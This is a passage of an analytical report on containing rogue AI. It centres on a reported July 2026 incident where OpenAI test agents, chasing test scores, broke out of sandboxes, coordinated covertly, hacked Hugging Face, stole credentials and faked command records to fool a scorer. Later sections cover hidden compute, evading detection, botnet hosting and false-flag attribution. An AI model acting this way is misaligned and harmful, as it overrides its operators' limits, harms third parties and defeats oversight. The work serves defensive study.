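Gruetzemacher proposes making shutdowns less harmful in advance, for example by securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Fewer people would then die in a necessary shutdown, and officials would be more willing to order it. Preparation could also make a narrower shutdown possible. If a data centre's operator had already identified every network connection and power supply serving each group of AI servers, and had practised disconnecting them, it could isolate one group in an emergency without cutting off access to hospital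 records stored in the same building.

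## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the defenders' powers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI controlled the agents' machines, accounts and models, so it already had nearly every power that police, access providers and cloud companies would otherwise have to combine. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not start doing so until 22 days after a security alert led its staff to them.

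Hugging Face published the first of three investigations, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, after CrowdStrike had helped check its main findings. On the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described what the agents did and why. The researchers, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their remit did not cover the company's response, so the public account of that response comes mostly from OpenAI.

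### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent passes by capturing a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. OpenAI switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software through Artifactory, an internal OpenAI package store with an internet connection.

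The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. Because they all shared Artifactory, some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

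| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the defenders did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| 5–7 July | Had overloaded Artifactory the night before | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | No response from OpenAI until 19 July |
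| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected them and cut them off |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked if its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping runs |
| 20 July | | The two companies realised they had the same intruder |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research models |

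### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered.

On 27 June, a day after agents gained administrator access to Artifactory, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The diagnosis was correct, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

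OpenAI does not explain this decision. One likely reason is that the activity may have looked normal, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. A company that found the same scan coming from its payroll system would probably have reacted differently.

### A clean-up that lasted two days

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and knocked it offline. Responders who investigated the next day found an administrator account that no employee had created, as well as scripts that had been added to let agents run commands. They took the system down, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect.

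The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory. By the afternoon they had a new message board, which stored messages in folder names.

The rebuild worked as a takedown for less than 48 hours. OpenAI itself restarted the agents, so this was not the kind of regrowth seen in botnets. Responders had closed the hole they knew about but left the conditions that had led agents to look for one. Some of the tasks were still impossible, and all the agents still shared a system with a path to the internet.

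The research model had also been trained while agents had access to the earlier message board and the internet. OpenAI later found that this training had reinforced unauthorised communication between agents. Deleting the old messages could not undo that. Defenders cleaning up after a botnet don't face this problem, because a bot doesn't change its behaviour after a takedown unless its operator rewrites it.

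### What Hugging Face could and could not stop

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

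The models controlled the hijacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face, which each server checked for new commands every five seconds. They also relayed traffic through a machine that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account at another service. The models kept running under OpenAI's control, so OpenAI could have ended the attack by shutting them down.

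At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, in something like an accidental partial shutdown. By then, all 11 agents that an AI analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Activity on the message board fell sharply, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's private source code early on 13 July and, hours later, stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials.

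Unlike OpenAI, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but it could not switch off the models and did not know whose they were. It could only defend its own systems and ask others for help. Its monitoring used language models to pick out real signals from routine security data, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal to get the agents locked out of the rented machine. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

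Hugging Face then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker's thousands of small automated actions had achieved. The agents reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company's fuller account, reports about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

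### Models that refused to help the investigators

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked it. The work involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *When the Defenders Got Locked Out* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company.

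Wijk and colleagues ran into the same obstacle while working at OpenAI's offices. The company's cybersecurity filters interfered with their analysis until it gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. They called this access crucial to their work.

In this case, a provider's power to refuse service hindered only the defenders, whom it is supposed to favour, because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent safeguards for the agents. The problem is fairly easy to solve in advance. Providers can approve known security teams for fuller access, and OpenAI (2026) admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run on one's own hardware. Open weights may leave a developer unable to shut a model down, but here they gave Hugging Face a model that nobody could withhold.

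Relying on AI for an investigation carries risks. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out. Hugging Face avoided investigating with a model involved in the attack by using another developer's model, but this was luck, since it did not yet know which models had attacked it.

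### How the two companies made the connection

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found the stolen signing key and code for forging credentials with it. Earlier agents had left both in a part of Artifactory that anyone with access to the system could read without logging in. The new agents used them to regain administrator access, without hidden software or help from the agents that had stolen the key. To prevent this, defenders would have had to stop those earlier agents, find what they had left behind, and replace the key.

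An alert about unusual activity reached OpenAI at 12:03 that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a research cluster. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An AI trying to stay hidden might have used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

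On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face said it had already done so, which is how OpenAI realised the two cases were the same. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have connected the cases three days earlier, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found those details.

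### Hours to act, ten days to find the last copy

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. That day the company also blocked ExploitGym from running and began cutting the research sandboxes off from outside networks. It later removed Artifactory from the sandboxes.

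Stopping the models took longer. By 23 July staff reported that all work using the family of research models had stopped, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. Two days later it halted all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. It then found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI describes this last checkpoint as "low-traffic", which may be why staff missed it. There is no sign that an agent hid it. A company can overlook one of its own models on systems it controls, and copies that an AI has deliberately scattered would be much harder to find. Keeping a complete, current list of every running model would be a simple precaution.

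Staff found the message board and the network route on the first day but did not treat them as an emergency, so the 22 days between the June alert and the shutdown are little evidence of how hard the agents were to detect. More legal powers would not have helped, because OpenAI already had the authority to stop the run. The speed of the eventual response is a poor guide to other cases, because these agents did little to resist being shut down, and stopping a rogue AI spread over several companies' machines would require each company to reach the same conclusion.

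### Agents that were not trying to survive

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons for joining the attack that appeared in 100 agents' written reasoning. In 97 cases, the reasons included getting information about the scorer (the program that marks the test) or access to it. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it by the intended method. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

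The researchers found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human notice. Agents worked around automated security checks, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records of commands, but the fakes were small tests of ways to fool the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents reported that their credentials no longer worked, and others simply waited. One mistook the lockout for an overloaded service. OpenAI's report describes the theft of credentials, datasets and source code, but no attempt to copy the model's weights to outside machines.

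Some agents even sacrificed their own runs, carrying out experiments that could crash their sandbox or make them fail their task, so that other agents could learn from the result. This behaviour could be very useful to a rogue AI that needed only some of its copies to survive. Defenders would then face copies willing to expose themselves to find out how the defences worked.

Defenders also could not rely on the agents to report each other. The researchers found at most six agents that considered alerting a human or otherwise reporting what was happening, and none of them did so. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and one group dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

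The incident therefore shows how a company handled agents that broke rules in pursuit of a test score. An AI trying to survive would probably have been harder to stop. In other respects, the defenders' job may have been unusually hard, because they were not expecting anything like this attack and OpenAI had left off protections that its customers' agents normally have. OpenAI later found in an experiment that its standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

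### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out while working. It had used such monitors before, but not on the tests involved in the attack. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying finding. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

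This rule would have changed the outcome on 27 June if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most serious. The staff knew the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false positive. If someone had been paged at once on 19 July, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets.

OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent across the company. As a step toward its goal of fully autonomous shutdowns, it is building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody responds when paged. Other rules will specify which behavior requires escalation, including unauthorized coordination between agents, and which teams must respond.

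OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a fair test, because the company had used what it learned from the attack to make the monitors better at spotting these behaviors. The agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning, and a monitor that reads reasoning would be less useful against a model that left its plans out.

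According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That makes it more important to be able to stop agents quickly, and to be willing to accept the disruption. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behavior, was still on hold in late August.

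The new rules also specify who can approve a restart. In July, OpenAI resumed the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over Artifactory, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been using it for. A requirement to explain the agents' behavior before resuming the tests might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even if nobody had acted on the earlier alert.

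## How much computing power each side can use

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on chips that OpenAI controlled and paid for. A rogue AI that had left its developer would need other hardware and would have to hide its activity there. Defenders can buy, rent and pool computing power openly. How much this helps them depends on how much hardware a hidden AI could get and how well defenders can use their larger supply for protection.

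### METR's 2024 estimate

In November 2024 METR examined whether rogue AI agents could multiply to a large scale, and found no decisive barrier. It expected them to pay for hardware with money from fraud, such as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades an employee to send money to the wrong account. METR thought that agents with 5 percent of this market could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year and use the money to buy or rent chips while hiding their identity.

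METR used 10,000 H100-equivalents as a hardware benchmark. This unit measures a chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, calculates it by dividing the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Renting 10,000 H100s for a year at an illustrative $2.50 per chip-hour would cost about $219 million. In 2023, American victims reported about $2.9 billion in losses from business email compromise to the FBI. Five percent of that is $145 million, enough to rent about 6,600 chips for a year. A very successful criminal operation could therefore reach METR's benchmark, but the agents would have to take that share from established gangs, launder the money and find willing suppliers.

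METR also thought the authorities would find it impractical to track down all the hardware if the agents spread it over many hidden clusters. Its staff disagreed about how seriously to take the scenario.

### What agents could sustain in early 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, suggests that agents were still far from that scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside AI companies could not hide a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

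According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an agent could get roughly as much computing power as the employee it worked for could. At Anthropic, a METR researcher playing a rogue AI found a way to set up enough unmonitored hardware to run about one copy of a leading model. The company still owned that hardware and could switch it off.

The agents were also bad at making money. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. This result casts doubt on the income METR imagined in 2024, though stealing money may be easier for an agent than building a business in four days.

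These limits may already be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, reports that abilities useful for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. Running a fraudulent business takes different skills, so the paper is only indirect evidence about how much hardware an agent could now pay for.

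### Why a botnet of TV boxes can't run a large model

Kimwolf controlled about two million devices, but very few machines in a botnet like that could help run a large model. A cheap TV box or router has at most a few gigabytes of memory, and its own software needs some of that. The 500-billion-parameter model described earlier takes up 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half its size. If each device could spare one gigabyte, the AI would need 500 devices to hold one copy.

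The devices would then have to work together over home internet connections. A model generates one token at a time, passing numbers through its layers in a fixed order for each one. If this model had 100 layers, each would take up about five gigabytes, so five devices would have to share each layer. They could calculate their parts at the same time, but would then have to combine the results and send them to the five devices holding the next layer. If each layer took two transfers of 20 milliseconds, one token would take four seconds and a 1,000-token answer more than an hour. The devices' slow processors would add to that time. A server built for AI could generate the same answer in under a minute.

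The devices could work on many answers at once, so their total output would be higher than this suggests, but each agent would still be extremely slow. The arrangement would also be fragile. If each device had a 99.9 percent chance of staying online for an hour, the chance that all 500 would do so is only about 61 percent. The AI could keep spare copies of each piece, but that would require more devices.

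Hijacked gaming computers would be much more useful. A good graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 21 cards could hold the compressed model. Each card could hold several layers, so a token would need only about 21 transfers, and a 1,000-token answer would take about seven minutes. This is realistic, since Petals, a volunteer project, ran a 176-billion-parameter model across consumer graphics cards at about one token per second. A rogue AI doing the same in secret would risk the owners noticing the heat, the fan noise or the slow games.

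### What a strong open-weight model needs

Running a large model outside a botnet takes modest hardware. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model published in July 2025, has one trillion parameters. At four bits each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on one machine with room left for the text it is working on.

Many companies sell or rent servers with eight H100s. One copy of a model can serve dozens of agents at once because the server processes their requests together. At one copy per server, 10,000 H100s could run 1,250 copies, which could serve 37,500 agents if each copy served 30.

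Larger models would reduce the number of copies. A model with ten trillion parameters would take up about five terabytes at four bits each, so a single copy would need eight of these servers with fast connections between them. The same 10,000 chips could run only about 156 copies. A supplier would also notice an order for eight linked servers more easily than an order for one.

### One chip in 1,600

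According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and METR's benchmark was 1/1,600 of that amount. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the benchmark was 1/1,200.

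| Date | World's AI computing power, in H100-equivalents | 10,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024, sold | About 6.7 million | 1 in 670 |
| End of 2025, running | About 16 million | 1 in 1,600 |
| End of 2025, sold | About 20 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| End of 2026, sold, if the total triples again | About 60 million | 1 in 6,000 |

The figure for 2024 follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the total tripled in 2025. The figure for 2026 is a projection and may be slightly high. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would bring the total to roughly 53 million. Google's chips alone account for a lot of the growth. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 200 times METR's benchmark in a single quarter of 2026.

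A rogue AI with 10,000 H100-equivalents would also have far less hardware than any leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million in December 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. SpaceXAI used the least of the five developers compared, at about 615,000.

A hidden AI would fall further behind if it could not keep buying new chips. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agent capacity kept growing at that rate, an AI that kept the same hardware for a year would lose more than three quarters of its share.

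However, the same ratio makes the AI hard to find. Most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For a total of 20 million chips, an error that size would be hundreds of times METR's benchmark, so nobody could detect 10,000 missing chips by adding up sales figures. Investigators would need records of individual chips or customers.

Ownership of computing power is concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These five American companies could therefore use a very large amount of hardware against a rogue AI. But the 29 percent they don't own amounts to nearly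 six million H100-equivalents, and the AI would need only a tiny part of it.

### Finding flaws before an attacker does

Defenders can turn computing power into safety most directly by searching software for flaws and fixing them before an attacker finds them. An AI agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and tries to trigger it in an isolated copy of the program. If the program crashes or leaks data it should protect, the guess was right. The agent can then write a fix and repeat the attack to see whether it still works. Because each attempt gives a clear result, defenders can improve their chances by running more attempts. METR found that agents did best on tasks like this, where progress is easy to verify.

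Legitimate access can also give defenders better models, because a rogue AI could not openly apply to use a restricted one. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

The benefit of this head start is uncertain. A June review by Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, though a working exploit helps them decide which to fix first. The head start was also short, because Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, in June.

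Defenders can also use computing power to sort security alerts. Suppose a company gets a million alerts a day and a model reads 2,000 tokens of data about each. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost $2,000 a day. If the model wrongly flagged one alert in a thousand, staff would face 1,000 false alarms a day, too many to investigate properly. But the model could examine those 1,000 alerts again much more closely, using 100 times as many tokens on each, for only another $200. Small security teams could afford this, and a company with ample computing power could look closely at far more alerts.

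AI can also shorten the investigation after an intrusion. Hugging Face's agents reconstructed the July attack in hours, once the company found a model that would not refuse the work. Speed matters because investigators often discover other stolen credentials or compromised machines.

### From a published fix to an installed one

In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. A discovery by a few researchers could therefore protect most of the web, but only after the operators of millions of separate servers installed the fixes.

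According to TechTarget, word of the flaws leaked early, and organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. They could protect themselves this way because they controlled their own servers, but doing so turned some visitors away. SC Media reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but that nobody had reported mass exploitation. Intruders who wanted to stay hidden might have gone unnoticed, however.

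A security fix can help an attacker, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. This used to take a lot of time and expertise. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, did this for Firefox using fixes that had not yet reached users. Working alone in an offline sandbox, the model built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Each attack used a webpage that could have stolen files from the computer of anyone who opened it. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome, but thought that a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

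At the price assumed above, $1,000 would rent an eight-H100 server for about 50 hours. A rogue AI would need far fewer than 10,000 chips for this kind of attack, and the defenders' much larger supply would not make their users install updates any faster.

The faster an attacker can turn a published fix into an attack, the more machines will still be vulnerable. Suppose half of the unpatched machines install a fix each week. An attacker who needs three weeks will find 12.5 percent of the machines still vulnerable, while one who needs two days will find 82 percent. Finding flaws faster could even make this worse for a while, because every published fix gives attackers another opportunity. Automatic updates would help more than extra chips. So would keeping the details of a fix private until most users have it, although this is harder for open-source projects because they publish their code.

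### AI tools that hunt or crowd out a rogue AI

Vermeer, who considered shutting down the internet in a RAND paper, also discusses two ways to use AI directly against a rogue AI. One is a "hunter-killer" AI that would search networks for the rogue AI's copies and destroy them. The other is "digital vermin", programs that would spread across networks, modify themselves and compete with the rogue AI for computing power until it had too little to run.

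A tool built to hunt a rogue AI would have to be capable enough to defeat an adversary that adapts to it, and it would need access to a great many machines. Vermeer warns that the tool could itself become a rogue AI, or that the original one could take it over. If that happened, defenders would have given their opponent the access and computing power it lacked.

Crowding out would require less intelligence but almost complete coverage. Suppose a tenth of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or 1.6 million, were idle or badly protected. A program that filled 99 percent of these would leave 16,000 free, still more than METR's benchmark. The program would barely affect a light agent that used a model hosted elsewhere. It would also slow down computers at hospitals and businesses, and if it were designed to spread and change, it would be hard to remove afterwards.

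A safer version of the hunter would run only on machines whose owners allowed it. Companies already install security software that can inspect every program on a machine, and a cloud company could run a search tool on its own servers. This version would not need to spread by itself, and its operators could withdraw its credentials if it misbehaved. It would miss machines whose owners refused it or didn't know about it, but searching the willing owners' machines first would leave investigators fewer to search under court orders.

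### Many doors to guard

Defenders have far more computing power in total, but they use most of it for other things. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its hardware about evenly between research and serving roughly a billion users. Chips moved to defence would have to come from one or the other. Renting extra AI chips has also become more expensive, with prices rising by about 30 percent in early 2026. A rogue AI would face the same higher prices if it paid for its chips.

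Even a small share of existing computing power would give defenders more than a rogue AI might have. One percent of the computing power running at the end of 2025 was 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 16 times METR's benchmark of 10,000. But if 10,000 organisations shared that one percent equally, each would have 16 H100-equivalents, while an AI with 10,000 H100-equivalents could direct most of them at a single organisation.

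The AI also needs only one way in. If an organisation has 1,000 systems and each has a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that all of them do is about 37 percent. Real systems share weaknesses, so their chances aren't independent, but a large organisation can rarely count on having no weak point.

Pooling makes up for much of this when organisations use the same software. A fix for PHP or Firefox protects every user who installs it, so defenders don't have to divide their computing power among 10,000 organisations to find such flaws. Pooling helps much less with passwords left in public files or badly configured servers, because each organisation has to find its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with credentials they found in a public dataset.

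80,000 Hours points out that a rogue AI that wanted to stay on a network after getting in would have to keep its credentials working, create backups and leave consistent records, and that a single mistake could expose it. It would have to do this while using part of its limited hardware to earn money.

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when both sides invest more in finding flaws, attackers may benefit at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds the same fraction of them. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed.

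| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker has found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

If each side finds flaws independently and AI raises the share each finds from 10 to 50 percent, attacks become easier, but at 99 percent the attacker has almost no unfixed flaws left to exploit. Defenders with more computing power can get through the dangerous middle stage sooner. If they found and fixed 90 percent of the flaws while a rogue AI with less hardware found 30 percent, it could exploit only 3 percent of the flaws.

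The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find, that users install the fixes immediately and that nobody adds new flaws. The Firefox experiment shows how badly the second assumption can fail. The third may fail too, since AI now writes a lot of new software, although developers can have a model check the code before release.

Recent evidence is mixed and comes mostly from tests of particular skills. The June review of Mythos Preview found a clearer gain in exploiting flaws than in finding them, which favours attackers if it holds for later models. METR's early-2026 finding favours defenders against a rogue AI in particular, because the agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at technical tasks with quick feedback. Defenders can still use these agents productively because people can choose the strategy and check the results,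 whereas a rogue AI would have to rely on its own judgement.

The balance will probably differ between kinds of machines. A browser that updates itself within days could become very hard to attack as AI finds more of its flaws. A router whose manufacturer no longer issues updates gets no benefit from this, however much computing power defenders have, and remains open to any attacker who learns of a flaw.

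## How a capable AI could hide from, obtain or misuse legitimate access

Nearly all of the defenders' powers require an identified target, such as a computer to name in a warrant or an account to suspend. Owning most of the world's AI chips doesn't help them find an AI hidden on a few of those chips. A capable AI could stay hidden or lead investigators to blame someone else. It could also acquire lawful access of its own or steal the defenders' access.

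### Five years inside American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, provides the best evidence of how long skilled people can stay hidden. It broke into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a future conflict. American agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years, according to *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory from Australia's cybersecurity agency (ASD's ACSC) and its foreign partners.

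The hackers rely on "living off the land", which means using the administrative tools already on a network instead of installing malicious programs. They also log in with valid accounts. Security software that looks for malicious files finds none, and their activity looks like an employee's routine maintenance in the logs. The hackers study each organisation before breaking in and adapt their methods to it. They also relayed traffic through the KV botnet of old routers, so that it seemed to come from ordinary connections.

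To catch such an intruder, defenders must know what normal activity looks like and notice small departures from it, such as an administrator's account logging in at a strange hour. A rogue AI could learn employees' routines from their calendars and imitate them. The imitation might not need to be perfect, since OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to their own agents in June 2026 and still let it continue. Governments also disagree about what to look for. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control.

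The five-year figure covers only intrusions that somebody found, so others may have lasted longer. But Volt Typhoon had an easier task than many rogue AIs would. It needed little from its victims except continued access, so it could do nothing for months, whereas a rogue AI that is a large model needs expensive chips that their owners want to use. The hackers could also plan and store their files in China, beyond the reach of American courts, while a rogue AI might have no safe place to return to.

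### Finding the hardware

In their 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI, Barnett and colleagues say that one ability governments would need in an emergency is finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on, for example by tracing its IP address. In their optimistic case, the AI has spread to only a few data centres, which are easy to locate and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or a botnet, and finding them could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

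Tracing an address is hard when the AI passes its traffic through relays, because each relay reveals only the one before it. If there are four relays and investigators have a 60 percent chance of getting useful records from each operator, they have about a 13 percent chance (0.6^4) of reaching the source. With 20 independent trails, they would have about a 94 percent chance of tracing at least one to its source. An AI that communicates often therefore gives investigators many more chances to trace it, although trails that share a relay may all fail there.

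Barnett and colleagues also suggest using watermarks and tools that detect AI-written text. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone who knows it can recognise. A watermark could help identify an agent that relies on a hosted model, because the provider controls how the model generates text. But an AI running its own copy could leave the watermark out. AI-written text is also weak evidence of a rogue AI by itself, since more than a billion people use AI.

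Another approach is to track AI chips before anything goes wrong. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments could already track shipments through manufacturers and inspect data centres, with no technical obstacles. Moving the chips into a few registered data centres would take significant work, but any large group of chips elsewhere would then look suspicious. But location records can't show what a chip is running, so they would be more useful against smuggled hardware than against an AI hidden inside a legitimate company's data centre.

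Electricity use has the same limitation. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of eight American homes. That would stand out in a house but not in a data centre with thousands of similar servers. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, so a hidden AI would have a good reason to divide its hardware among many sites.

### Blaming the wrong attacker

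Even if defenders find the machines behind an attack, they may not know who or what is controlling them. Players faced this problem in "Robot Insurgency", a RAND exercise that Smith and colleagues ran in 2025. Of the 50 players across its four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

In the first half, a cyberattack struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when the AI agents behind the attack were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

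The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and they would want a forceful response to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players would want a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for that help at the same time.

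A rogue AI could exploit this conflict by leaving false evidence. In 2018, Russian hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers exposed the forgery about a month later, but the players in the RAND exercise had far less time than that to advise the president. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive responses. A convincing false clue could therefore do great harm even if investigators eventually saw through it.

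The players looked for measures that would make sense no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures would give investigators more time without requiring the United States to accuse anyone.

In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. This would threaten one of the defenders' main advantages, their ability to cooperate openly. An AI that could read their messages would know their plans, and one that could imitate an official's voice might send false instructions. The players wanted a separate, trusted way to communicate.

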